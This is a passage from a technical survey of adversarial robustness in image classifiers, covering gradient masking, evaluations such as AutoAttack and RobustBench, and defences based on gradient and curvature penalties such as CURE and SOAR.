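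PixelDefend uses a generative model to move an image towards a more probable one before classifying it. This takes so many operations that the gradient vanishes during backpropagation. BPDA also worked against this defence, lowering its accuracy from a claimed 46% to 9%.

The two defences without obfuscated gradients, cascade adversarial training and PGD training, were both forms of adversarial training. Cascade adversarial training was weak, with about 15% accuracy at ε = 0.015, where PGD training keeps over 70%. Athalye and colleagues could not push PGD training below its published accuracy. PGD training adds nothing to the network that would break a gradient, and Mądry and colleagues had already run all the checks for masking in their paper. Training on a multi-step attack also leaves less room for the accidental masking that FGSM training can cause, because a misleading gradient is much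 less likely to defeat seven steps from a random start than a single step.

### Weak attacks without masking

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, reached similar conclusions at the same time by another route. They defined a model's obscurity to an attack as

obscurity = true adversarial risk − risk measured with that attack

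Any stronger attack gives a lower bound on the true risk, and hence on the obscurity. To get one, they used SPSA, a gradient-free method. It draws a random pattern of +1s and −1s, one for each colour value, and measures the loss after a small move along the pattern and after the same move in the opposite direction. The difference gives an estimate of the slope along that pattern. SPSA averages many such estimates and then takes a step as PGD would. Because it measures the loss over a finite distance, it can estimate the overall slope despite small jumps like those in the jagged example.

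| Defence | Perturbation limit | Original kind of attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression, ImageNet | 2/255 | 15% | 0% (SPSA) |
| Random resizing and padding, ImageNet | 2/255 | 36% | 1% (gradient averaged over random draws) |
| Denoising network, ImageNet | 2/255 | 75% | 0% (PGD) |
| PixelDefend, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 75% | 10% (SPSA) |
| PGD training, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 47% | no lower |

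The denoising network had no masking at all. It was fully differentiable, and ordinary PGD through the whole model reduced it to 0%. Its designers had tested it with adversarial examples made on the undefended classifier, and it had won a public competition in which attackers could not see the defences. A test like that depends mostly on how similar the two models are. (The 75% for PixelDefend also comes from transferred examples, which is why it is so much higher than the 46% above.)

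SPSA was a weaker attack than PGD on the PGD-trained network, leaving it with 51% accuracy instead of 47%. SPSA succeeded and PGD failed on only 0.2% of images. Uesato and colleagues called this evidence "far from conclusive", but it is what one would expect if the network's gradients are useful to an attacker.

### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues listed five results that should not occur if an attack is working properly.

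- A one-step attack beats a multi-step one. The multi-step attack has more chances to correct its course, so it has probably got stuck in a poor local maximum.
- A gradient-free attack, or one that transfers examples from another model, beats an attack that uses the gradient. The gradient is extra information and should help. If it hurts, it is misleading.
- Random sampling within the limit finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack missed. The search is then doing worse than guessing.
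- Accuracy does not reach zero as ε grows without limit. An attacker who can change everything can replace the image with one from another class, so any remaining accuracy is a failure of the attack.
- A larger ε does not make the attack more successful. The larger region contains the smaller one, so true robust accuracy cannot rise and should normally fall.

The original evaluation of thermometer encoding showed the second sign. Examples transferred from another adversarially trained network reduced accuracy to 67%, while the attack with full access to the model left it at 80%. A generative classifier from 2019 showed the fourth sign. Attacks on MNIST did not reduce its accuracy to zero even at ε = 0.5, a perturbation large enough to make the task impossible.

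The five signs can reveal gradient masking but can't rule it out. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) objected in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat the absence of all five as proof of real robustness. Some defences that add random noise mask gradients without showing these signs.

### AutoAttack

Carlini and colleagues published guidelines for testing defences in 2019, but Croce and Hein found that even papers that tried to follow them could get the evaluation wrong. Croce and Hein wanted a test that needs no tuning for each new defence. They traced many failures to ordinary PGD's fixed step size and its use of the cross-entropy loss.

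Their replacement, Auto-PGD (APGD), adjusts its step size as it runs. It starts with steps of 2ε, long enough to cross the whole region, and explores broadly before refining the search with smaller steps. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has not improved since the last check and the step size was not halved at that check. After each halving, it returns to the best point found so far.

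The cross-entropy loss depends on the scale of the logits. Multiplying them all by 100 changes no prediction, but it can make the gradient vanish. Croce and Hein proposed the difference of logits ratio, or DLR:

DLR = −[z(y) − largest wrong logit] / [largest logit − third-largest logit]

If the logits are 3, 1 and 0 and the first class is correct, DLR is −(3 − 1)/(3 − 0) = −0.67. Multiplying all the logits by 100 doesn't change this value. DLR is positive only when the prediction is wrong, so it also tracks misclassification more closely than cross-entropy does.

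AutoAttack runs four attacks in turn, each on the images that survived the ones before.

1. APGD raises the cross-entropy loss for 100 steps, with no particular wrong class in view.
2. APGD uses a version of DLR that aims at one chosen class. It tries the nine wrong classes with the largest logits, for 100 steps each.
3. FAB, an earlier attack by Croce and Hein, looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses into a target class, treating the decision boundary as flat at each step. It works from the gradients of the logits and can succeed on some models with masked gradients.
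4. Square Attack uses no gradients. It makes random changes to the image and keeps those that help, for up to 5,000 tries.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. Croce and Hein ran the attacks on 49 published models without random components. For all but one, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. The exception was a network trained with a local linearity regulariser, whose robust accuracy of 52.84% was within 0.03 points of the published figure. Robust accuracy also dropped by more than 10 points for seven of the nine randomised models they tested.

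The results for each attack show why AutoAttack needs more than one attack. All six models below are CIFAR-10 models, tested at ε = 8/255 or 0.031.

| Defence | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 55.28% | 53.10% | 53.45% | 59.43% | 53.08% | 56.43% |
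| Feature scattering | 89.98% | 64.42% | 37.29% | 38.48% | 59.12% | 36.64% | 60.6% |
| Neural level sets | 81.30% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% | 43.17% |
| Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks | 93.79% | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% | 15.5% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |

For models trained with PGD or TRADES, accuracies under the three gradient attacks are within about two points of one another, and Square Attack lowers accuracy the least, as expected when gradients are informative. The neural level sets model has such large logits that its cross-entropy gradient is almost entirely zeros, so an attack on that loss barely reduces its accuracy. Ordinary PGD worked much better when Croce and Hein divided the logits by a constant.

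The accuracy of Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks, a method that shapes the network's input gradients during training, fell to 0.26%, hardly better than no defence. APGD on the cross-entropy loss alone reduced it to 2.06%, so a standard loss with a better choice of step size was enough to show that the published figure was too high.

### Attacks designed for one defence

Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack only as the minimum test for a new defence, and k-Winners-Take-All shows why further tests may be needed. This defence keeps the k largest outputs in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which outputs are kept, making the loss jump. These jumps were meant to make gradients useless to an attacker.

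Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, plotted the loss near a test image and found a series of plateaus, with jumps between them at perturbations of less than 0.1% of the colour range. Running PGD for 400 steps did not help, because the loss swung up and down and the attack found adversarial examples only by chance. They then estimated the average slope over a wider area, using 20,000 random perturbations at every step. After 100 steps, accuracy fell to 0% for a ResNet-18 with ordinary training, against an original claim of 13.1%, and to 0.16% for one with adversarial training, against a claim of 50.0%.

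k-Winners-Take-All had therefore made adversarial training worse. The attack inside the training loop faced the same jagged loss, and a network that trains on failed attacks doesn't learn to resist successful ones.

Tramèr and colleagues studied thirteen recent defences, including this one, and circumvented all of them without needing new techniques. Nearly all the original papers had included an adaptive attack, so researchers had heeded the earlier criticism. But they had often reused an attack that broke a previous defence without considering how the new defence differed.

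A defence could also appear robust without masking gradients if the attack optimised the wrong loss. *The Odds are Odd* (2019) proposed detecting adversarial examples by adding noise to an image and checking whether the logits shift, and reported detecting 71.4% of attacks at ε = 8/255. PGD on the usual loss produces images that the model classifies with abnormally high confidence, which makes them easy to detect. Tramèr and colleagues instead used PGD to match the logits of an ordinary image from another class. The simpler of the defence's two versions then detected only 17% of the attacks, and none once the attack also averaged over the noise.

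Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences. This limits what any fixed test, including AutoAttack, can show about an unusual defence.

### RobustBench

Croce and colleagues set up RobustBench with this limit in mind, admitting only models that AutoAttack is likely to measure well. A model must generally have non-zero gradients, always give the same output for the same image, and not run an optimisation loop while classifying. In their view, defences that break these rules mostly just make gradient attacks harder. Entrants must also provide a public paper and, in general, the trained model, which the maintainers test themselves.

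The maintainers also invite stronger results from outside, and list them in a separate column. AutoAttack gives a warning if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished. They added it because of k-Winners-Take-All, where the difference was more than 10 points. Running Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one reduced that model from 18.50% to 7.40%. (It is a different network from the two that Tramèr and colleagues attacked.)

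RobustBench lists 99 CIFAR-10 entries for ε = 8/255, and the gaps between the two columns are largest for models with an unusual component.

| Model | AutoAttack | Best known attack | Network without the component |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on a WideResNet-94-16 | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse on a RaWideResNet-70-16 | 72.08% | 68.94% | 71.07% |
| Stable Neural ODE | 71.28% | 64.20% | 66.56% |
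| k-Winners-Take-All | 18.50% | 7.40% | not listed |

MeanSparse takes a network that has already had adversarial training and replaces internal values close to their average with that average. This removes small variations, including ones a gradient attack would follow. Under AutoAttack, it scored 1.6 points above the original WideResNet, but under APGD with BPDA it scored 0.6 points below. On the second network, a gain of one point became a loss of about two. AutoAttack gave no warning for either MeanSparse model. The Stable Neural ODE also scored below the adversarially trained network it started from when attacked with adversarial examples transferred from that network.

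For adversarially trained networks without such additions, accuracy under the best known attack is at most 0.13 points lower than under AutoAttack. Where there is no gap, this may only mean that nobody has submitted a stronger attack.

### Newer attacks

Attacks have continued to improve since 2020. In *LAFEAT*, Yu, Gao and Xu trained an extra classifier on one of a network's intermediate layers and used PGD to raise that classifier's loss. The resulting images often fooled the full network too, even with several defences that had resisted ordinary PGD, such as feature scattering and neural level sets. Yu, Gao and Xu suggested that the loss can be flat around an image even when the network's internal features are not, which is a reason for caution about any defence that flattens the loss.

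According to *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), Li and colleagues found in 2025 that TRADES, an adversarial training method, can also mask gradients for some combinations of β, batch size and learning rate.

For well-tested adversarially trained models, though, the newer attacks have changed the figures very little. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, improved the choice of target class. AutoAttack aims at the nine wrong classes with the largest logits, but on ImageNet that leaves out 990 others. MALT takes the 100 most likely wrong classes and estimates how far away each one is:

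distance to class j ≈ [z(y) − z(j)] / ‖∇z(y) − ∇z(j)‖

The numerator is the logit gap the attack has to close, and the denominator is how fast that gap closes as the image moves. A class with a gap of 3 that closes at a rate of 3 is nearer than a class with a gap of 2 that closes at a rate of 1, even though its logit is lower. For a linear model, the formula gives the exact ℓ2 distance. MALT then runs APGD against the nine nearest classes by this measure. On one ImageNet image, it succeeded by targeting the class with the 52nd-largest logit.

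Melamed and colleagues tested MALT on nine robust models. It broke every image that AutoAttack broke and a few more, and ran about five times as fast on ImageNet. But the extra images lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.07 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.06 on ImageNet, where the strongest model fell from 59.90% to 59.84%. On CIFAR-10, choosing targets better could not lower accuracy further, because AutoAttack already tries all nine wrong classes.

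In *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, a conference paper from April 2026, Al-Najjar and Jelasity started APGD on the cross-entropy loss and then switched to the DLR loss. One version of this attack reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained WideResNet-70-16 on CIFAR-10 to 70.74% in 23 minutes, while AutoAttack's targeted APGD took 2 hours and 45 minutes to reduce it to 70.73%. Together, the two attacks reduced it to 70.65%, 0.04 points below the AutoAttack figure on RobustBench.

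## From 2017: penalties on the slope and curvature of the loss

Adversarial training makes the loss less steep around the training images, but it does so indirectly and needs an attack on every image. A smoothness regulariser adds a measure of steepness or curvature directly to the training loss. The idea is older than the study of adversarial examples, as Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun introduced double backpropagation in 1992 to make networks more accurate on new data. Their method penalises the gradient of the loss with respect to the input.

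### Penalising the input gradient

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, used double backpropagation as a defence. They trained networks to minimise

L(x, y) + λ‖∇L(x, y)‖²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. A forward and a backward pass give the loss and its gradient at the image. A second backward pass, through the calculation of that gradient, gives the change in the weights that would shrink it. Training never has to search for an adversarial example.

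On handwritten digits, house numbers and letters, the penalised networks usually had the highest accuracy on strong FGSM examples generated using other networks. Adversarial examples generated using the penalised networks still fooled them, and fooled every other network too. Ross and Doshi-Velez reported accuracy only for one-step attacks, because iterative attacks on the penalised networks often produced digits that really looked like the target class.

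A gradient penalty does almost the same thing as one-step adversarial training when ε is small. If the loss is linear near x, an attacker can raise it by at most ε times the dual norm of the gradient. For an ℓ∞ limit the dual norm is the ℓ1 norm, the sum of absolute values, and for an ℓ2 limit it is the ℓ2 norm. If the gradient is (3, −4), an attacker who can change each coordinate of x by up to 0.1 can raise the loss by 0.1 × (3 + 4) = 0.7, and one who can move x a Euclidean distance of up to 0.1 can raise it by 0.1 × 5 = 0.5.

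Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, put this result into the training loss of Goodfellow and colleagues, which averages the loss on the clean image and on its FGSM version:

½ L(x) + ½ [L(x) + ε‖∇L(x)‖₁] = L(x) + (ε/2)‖∇L(x)‖₁

To first order, FGSM training penalises the ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient with respect to the input. Training on one-step ℓ2 attacks penalises the ℓ2 norm. Double backpropagation uses nearly the same penalty but squares the norm.

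Experiments on CIFAR-10 with small convolutional networks agreed with the formula. Gradient penalties, one-step training and PGD training all gave about the same trade-off between clean accuracy and vulnerability. But Simon-Gabriel and colleagues measured vulnerability to changes of only 0.5% of the colour range, about a sixth of the usual limit of 8/255. The linear approximation gets worse further from the image, and the methods no longer give similar results. Mądry and colleagues had found that, at the full 8/255, PGD training was effective against PGD-20 and FGSM training was useless.

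Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also refined the earlier argument that high-dimensional inputs are easier to attack. In a linear model with a fixed average weight, the worst-case damage grows in proportion to the number of inputs. But real networks start with smaller weights when they have more inputs, and they prove that the damage at the start of training grows with the square root of that number for many standard designs. The same growth appeared in trained networks, although strong PGD training largely removed it. They also found that gradients shrank on the training images during training but grew on the test images, which is a warning for every method in this family.

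A different penalty acts on the logits instead of the loss. The Jacobian J is a table of slopes with one row per class and one column per input value, and its Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, started from the same first-order distance to a decision boundary that MALT later used, the logit gap divided by the rate at which it closes. They derived the bound

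distance to the nearest boundary ≥ smallest logit gap / (√2 ‖J‖)

which holds to first order. Ordinary training widens the gap in the numerator, and the penalty shrinks the denominator.

Jakubovitz and Giryes added the penalty in a second training phase, after ordinary training. Their main test was DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly treats the decision boundaries as flat and steps to the nearest one. On CIFAR-10, the average perturbation that DeepFool needed rose from 1.21% of the image's ℓ2 norm to 3.42% with the penalty alone, and to 6.03% when it was combined with FGSM training. Clean accuracy with the penalty alone was 89.16%, up from 88.79% without it. They also tested FGSM and an attack that changes a few influential pixels, but not PGD, so their results provide little evidence about accuracy at a fixed perturbation limit under a strong attack.

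### How a small gradient can hide a nearby error

A penalty on the gradient of the loss can be tiny even if a decision boundary is close, because cross-entropy flattens out when a network is very confident. The Jacobian penalty partly avoids this weakness. In an example with two classes, an attacker can change a single input by δ, in units of ε. Network A has a gap of 1 − 2δ between the correct and the wrong logit, and network B has the same logits multiplied by 10.

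| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of correct class at δ = 0 | 73% | 99.995% |
| Loss at δ = 0 | 0.31 | 0.00005 |
| Slope of the loss at δ = 0 | 0.54 | 0.0009 |
| Slope of the logit gap | −2 | −20 |
| Nearest error | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.5 |
| Loss at δ = 1 | 1.31 | 10.0 |

Scaling up the logits lowers the cross-entropy and cuts the slope of the loss by a factor of about 600, which lowers the gradient penalty. It adds no robustness, because both networks go wrong at exactly the same point. It also increases the slope of the logit gap tenfold, which would increase a Jacobian penalty.

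Ross and Doshi-Velez saw an extreme case in defensive distillation, an earlier defence that trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first. On two of their three datasets, the distilled network's gradients were so small that the computer rounded them to zero, so FGSM returned the images unchanged. The network looked robust until they attacked it with adversarial examples generated from another model. Because of this effect, called gradient masking, any result for a gradient penalty depends heavily on the attack used.

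### A gradient penalty on ImageNet

For several years gradient penalties seemed much weaker than adversarial training on large images. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, narrowed most of that gap with a simple version of the penalty. They trained a Swin transformer, a network that splits an image into patches and compares them within small windows, to minimise

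0.8 L(x, y) + 1.2 (ε/σ)‖∇L(x, y)‖₁

with ε = 4/255. The constant σ = 0.225 allows for the rescaling of the colour values before they enter the network. All the images in training were clean. The robust accuracies come from AutoAttack.

| Training | Clean | ε = 1/255 | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
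| PGD training, 3 steps | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

Training with the penalty needed five passes through the network per batch, compared with eight for PGD training, and took about 63% as long. The two methods' accuracies were almost equal at small perturbation limits but differed by 4.5 points at 4/255, as one would expect if the penalty controls only the linear part of the loss. A heavier penalty raised robust accuracy to 52.48% but lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points.

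Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues checked for gradient masking in several ways, and the results are consistent with gradients that are useful to an attacker. Doubling the number of steps in AutoAttack's gradient attacks broke only 0.02% more images, and adding further attacks broke 0.08% more. Examples transferred from the PGD-trained network left accuracy at 63.59%, compared with 54% under a direct PGD attack. Accuracy also fell smoothly to zero as ε grew.

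Success depended on the activation function, which each unit in a network applies to its input. The slope of the usual ReLU jumps from 0 for negative inputs to 1 for positive ones. GeLU and SiLU have a similar shape, but their slopes change gradually. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues swapped the activations in a ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network, and trained each version both ways.

| Activation | Gradient penalty: clean | Gradient penalty: AutoAttack | PGD training: clean | PGD training: AutoAttack |
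|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| GeLU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 60.58% | 33.40% |

The penalty depends on the slopes of the network's activation functions. With ReLU, a small change to the weights can push a unit across zero and change the penalty abruptly, and the derivative used in training doesn't account for this jump. PGD training avoids the problem because it lowers the loss itself. The result probably helps explain why earlier gradient penalties, many of which used ReLU networks, performed poorly. Performance also crashed on smooth networks if the initial learning rate was too high.

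On CIFAR-10 the penalty again came close to adversarial training, but the adversarially trained baseline was weak. The penalty reached 39.60% accuracy under AutoAttack and PGD training reached 42.05% on the same 18-layer network, while RobustBench lists a ResNet-18 with 52.48% and no added training images.

In a further experiment on ImageNet, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained the gradients of the logits to line up with the edges in the image, without penalising the size of the gradients. The network reached 35.02% accuracy under AutoAttack, so robustness apparently depends on where in the image a network is sensitive as well as how sensitive it is.

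### Curvature before and after adversarial training

If the gap at larger ε comes from the non-linear part of the loss, the natural next step is to penalise curvature. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) measured how adversarial training affects curvature, then penalised curvature with a method called CURE.

For a CIFAR-10 image, the Hessian H is a 3,072 by 3,072 table of second derivatives of the loss. Each of its eigenvalues gives the curvature along one direction in the input space, and all of them are zero if the loss is exactly linear. Computing the whole table is expensive, but its effect on a single direction z needs only two gradients:

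Hz ≈ [∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)] / h

A finite step h has a second advantage. The logits of a ReLU network are exactly linear in a tiny region around almost every image, so their true second derivatives there are zero. A larger step captures the changes in slope that an attack would encounter.

The researchers fine-tuned an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 on DeepFool examples for 20 epochs, or passes through the data. Starting from an existing network let them isolate the effect of the attacked images. Averaged over 100 test images, a few eigenvalues were large before fine-tuning and the rest were close to zero. Afterwards the large ones were much smaller. The same happened on images of house numbers.

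An attack with one step does almost as well as one with twenty when the loss is nearly linear, so the lower curvature also reduced the advantage of PGD-20 over FGSM. At ε = 4/255, the original network had 38.0% accuracy under FGSM and 0.2% under PGD-20, while the fine-tuned network had 61.0% and 56.9%.

### The distance to the nearest error

To relate curvature to robustness, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues analysed a two-class problem in which the loss near an image is quadratic:

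L(x + r) ≈ L(x) + g·r + ½ r·Hr

Here g is the gradient at x and r is the perturbation. The model makes an error when the loss reaches log 2, or 0.69. Let c be the amount by which the loss must rise to get there, ν the largest eigenvalue of H (assumed not to be negative) and u its direction, with length 1. Their Theorem 1 puts the ℓ2 length of the smallest successful perturbation r* between two values:

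(‖g‖/ν) [√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1] ≤ ‖r*‖ ≤ (|g·u|/ν) [√(1 + 2νc/(g·u)²) − 1]

A perturbation of length a can raise the loss by at most ‖g‖a through the slope and ½νa² through the curvature, and it can succeed only if these add up to at least c. Setting their sum equal to c and solving for a gives the lower bound. For the upper bound, the attacker moves along u, where the loss rises by |g·u|a + ½νa², until the rise reaches c. The shortest successful perturbation can be no longer than this one.

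The two bounds are equal if the gradient points along the direction of greatest curvature. On CIFAR-10, the cosine of the angle between these two directions averaged 0.43 before adversarial fine-tuning and 0.90 after, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions. So the lower bound should be a fair estimate of the distance if the quadratic approximation holds.

Suppose c = 0.5, which corresponds to a probability of about 82% for the correct class. The lower bound is then as follows.

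| Curvature ν | Distance with slope ‖g‖ = 1 | Distance with slope ‖g‖ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Cutting the curvature from 24 to 3 doubles the distance in the first column. Removing the remaining curvature raises the distance only from 0.33 to 0.50. With no curvature, the distance is the margin divided by the slope, c/‖g‖, so only a larger margin or a gentler slope can increase it further. The margin cannot grow much, because cross-entropy is never negative and c is at most 0.69.

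The second column shows why a gradient penalty alone can have little effect. Halving the slope doubles the distance to an error when the loss has no curvature, but at high curvature it increases that distance only from 0.17 to 0.18.

### The CURE penalty and its results

The sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the average of ‖Hz‖² over random directions z. Estimating that average well would take many gradients per image. Since only a few eigenvalues are large, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used a single direction for each training image that is likely to have high curvature, the sign of the gradient scaled to length 1.

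1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the image.
2. Take its sign, scale it to length 1 and call it z.
3. Move the image by hz and compute the gradient again.
4. Add γ‖∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)‖² to the ordinary loss, and update the weights.

CURE shifts the image in the same direction as FGSM, but it penalises the difference between the loss gradients at the shifted and original images rather than training on the loss at the shifted image. Penalising curvature in this one direction also reduced the estimated total curvature over all directions.

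The researchers fine-tuned normally trained networks for 20 epochs with the Adam optimiser, lowering the learning rate from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶. They raised h from 0 to 1.5 over the first five epochs and set γ to 4 for a ResNet-18 and 8 for a WideResNet-28-10. Because z has length 1, a step of 1.5 changes each of the 3,072 colour values by 0.027. That is close to the attack limit of 0.031 if colours run from 0 to 1. But the paper gives a range of 0 to 255, on which the same step would be a small fraction of one brightness level, so anyone repeating the experiment would first need to work out which range was used.

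Computing the penalty takes two backward passes, compared with around ten for a strong attack inside the training loop. The CIFAR-10 results are for PGD-20 at ε = 8/255, and the adversarial training figures come from Mądry and colleagues.

| Network and test | Ordinary training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, clean | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, PGD-20 | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
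| WideResNet, clean | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| WideResNet, PGD-20 | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

On house numbers, CURE had 28.4% under PGD-10 at ε = 12/255, compared with 33% for adversarial training.

PGD with 40 or 100 steps lowered the WideResNet's accuracy only from 41.4% to 41.1%. The gradient-free SPSA attack was weaker than PGD, with accuracy at 44.5%, so neither result suggested gradient masking.

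AutoAttack later lowered the measured accuracy slightly. Croce and Hein measured 38.50% on a CURE network whose clean accuracy of 83.11% matches the WideResNet, although RobustBench labels it a ResNet-18. APGD on the cross-entropy loss left this network at 41.72%, close to the PGD result, and targeted attacks with the DLR loss caused the further drop. A second CURE network fell from a published 36.3% to 33.70%. These corrections are modest for a defence of that period. Under AutoAttack, however, the first network trails that of Mądry and colleagues, which has 44.04%, by 5.5 points, up from 4.4.

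### How much of the robustness comes from low curvature

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues argued that adversarially trained networks are robust because their loss has lower curvature. CURE is good evidence that lower curvature contributes to robustness, since its penalty raised robust accuracy from zero to 38.5% without training on the loss at attacked images.

Theory also gives a reason to expect a strong effect. Theorem 1 treats slope and curvature as separate quantities, but a loss that stays linear over a wide region cannot be steep. If the loss were exactly linear throughout the allowed region, L(x + δ) and L(x − δ) would average to L(x). Since the loss is never negative, neither could exceed 2L(x). An image with a loss below 0.35 would then be safe from every attack within the limit.

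The shortfall against adversarial training is harder to fit with the claim in its full form. The curvature profile of the CURE network was very similar to that of the adversarially fine-tuned one, so if average curvature at the images settled the matter, one would expect similar robustness. This comparison isn't clean, however. The accuracies for adversarial training belong to the networks of Mądry and colleagues, and the curvature profile belongs to a different network, fine-tuned on DeepFool examples. The researchers themselves suggested that their second-order analysis misses higher-order effects, or that they had chosen γ and h poorly. (A 2019 re-test of CURE used softplus, a smooth alternative to ReLU.)

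The two robust Swin transformers, one trained with the gradient penalty and the other with PGD, are a better-matched comparison. At clean test images, the average gradient length was 0.31 for both, and curvature relative to slope was 2.15 for the penalised network and 2.17 for the PGD-trained one. Yet the PGD-trained network was 4.5 points more robust at ε = 4/255. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues followed the loss from each clean image towards an attacked version. A short distance from the clean image, the penalised network's curvature rose well above the PGD-trained network's, followed by its slope and loss. The researchers suggested that the penalty may overfit to the clean images.

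So low curvature at the image is not enough, and the claim is more defensible if it refers to curvature across the whole allowed region. PGD training uses points from all over that region, while CURE compares only two points and a gradient penalty uses one.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense via Local Flatness Regularization*, extended the gradient penalty to the region by penalising the steepest slope anywhere in it. If γ is now the largest value of ‖∇L‖₁ within the limit, then

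L(x + δ) ≤ L(x) + εγ for every allowed δ

A bound based on the steepest slope of the loss needs no linear or quadratic approximation, because the loss cannot rise faster than that slope. Finding the steepest point requires an inner search, so the method loses much of its computational advantage over PGD training. The search may also miss that point, so the method cannot guarantee the bound in practice.

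On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the method had 96.82% accuracy under PGD-40, compared with 95.37% for PGD training. From plots of two test images, Xu and colleagues concluded that flatness matters and linearity does not. But a flat loss is also linear, with a slope near zero, so the plots cannot show which property matters. All the tests were on MNIST, and none used a gradient-free attack, which is a serious gap for a method that works by making gradients small.

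### Second-order penalties and certificates

In *SOAR*, Ma, Faghri and colleagues (2020) combined slope and curvature in one penalty. They approximated the loss as quadratic, as in Theorem 1, and looked for an upper limit on how much it could rise within the allowed region. Finding the exact maximum inside an ℓ∞ cube is NP-hard, so they enclosed the cube in a ball, which on CIFAR-10 has a radius of √3,072 ε, or about 55ε. Like CURE's penalty, theirs requires only gradients at two nearby points.

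Early versions of these penalties failed because the networks' predictions were too confident. In a logistic model with predicted probability p and label y (0 or 1), the gradient is proportional to p − y and the curvature to p(1 − p). Both approach zero as the model becomes certain of the right answer. In the earlier example, network B's error is at δ = 0.5, but a quadratic approximation at the original input places it at about 8.7. Ma and colleagues found that their networks became nearly 100% confident, which kept the penalty small. They therefore computed both the penalty and the loss one attack step away from the image, where the network is less sure.

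This appeared to work until the parts of AutoAttack were run separately. All results below are for a 10-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255.

| Training | Clean | PGD-20 | APGD, targeted DLR | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 80.64% | 42.86% | 38.99% | 47.84% |
| TRADES | 75.61% | 45.38% | 40.27% | 46.16% |
| Slope penalty only | 65.84% | 32.28% | 27.56% | 35.92% |
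| SOAR | 87.95% | 56.06% | 18.25% | 35.94% |

Under PGD-20, SOAR beat TRADES by more than ten points. When the attack used a loss based on differences between logits, SOAR did worse than the slope penalty alone. Square Attack reduced SOAR's accuracy by 20 points more than PGD-20 did, which is a warning sign of gradient masking. Ma and colleagues acknowledged that masking was probably part of the explanation, but argued that it was not all of it, because no attack reduced accuracy to zero. They also reported that they could not reproduce CURE's results.

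Curvature can also support a proof. The lower bound in Theorem 1 is only an estimate because CURE measures curvature near one image, but it becomes a guarantee if ν is a limit on the curvature everywhere. Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, worked out such a limit for networks with smooth activations, layer by layer, and applied it to the gap f between the correct logit and a wrong one. To certify an image x₀, they minimise

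½‖x − x₀‖² + ηf(x)

The first term curves upwards by the same amount in every direction. If η is small enough relative to the curvature of f, the whole expression also curves upwards and has a single minimum, which a computer can find reliably. The value at this minimum gives a distance within which no ℓ2 attack can succeed, and η can be chosen to make that distance as large as possible. When the minimising point lies on the decision boundary, it is the closest adversarial example. This happened in 44% of cases for a two-layer MNIST network and 20% for a four-layer one.

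Adding the curvature limit to the training loss made the certificates much stronger. Certified accuracy was 69.79% for two layers, 57.78% for three and 53.19% for four, while a rival method that tracks the range of possible values through the network had about 45% at each depth. The main obstacle is that the limits become looser as layers are added, which lowers certified accuracy. These results are for small fully connected networks on handwritten digits, which are much smaller than the WideResNets on which CURE and PGD training are compared.

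## 2019: training the loss to be locally linear

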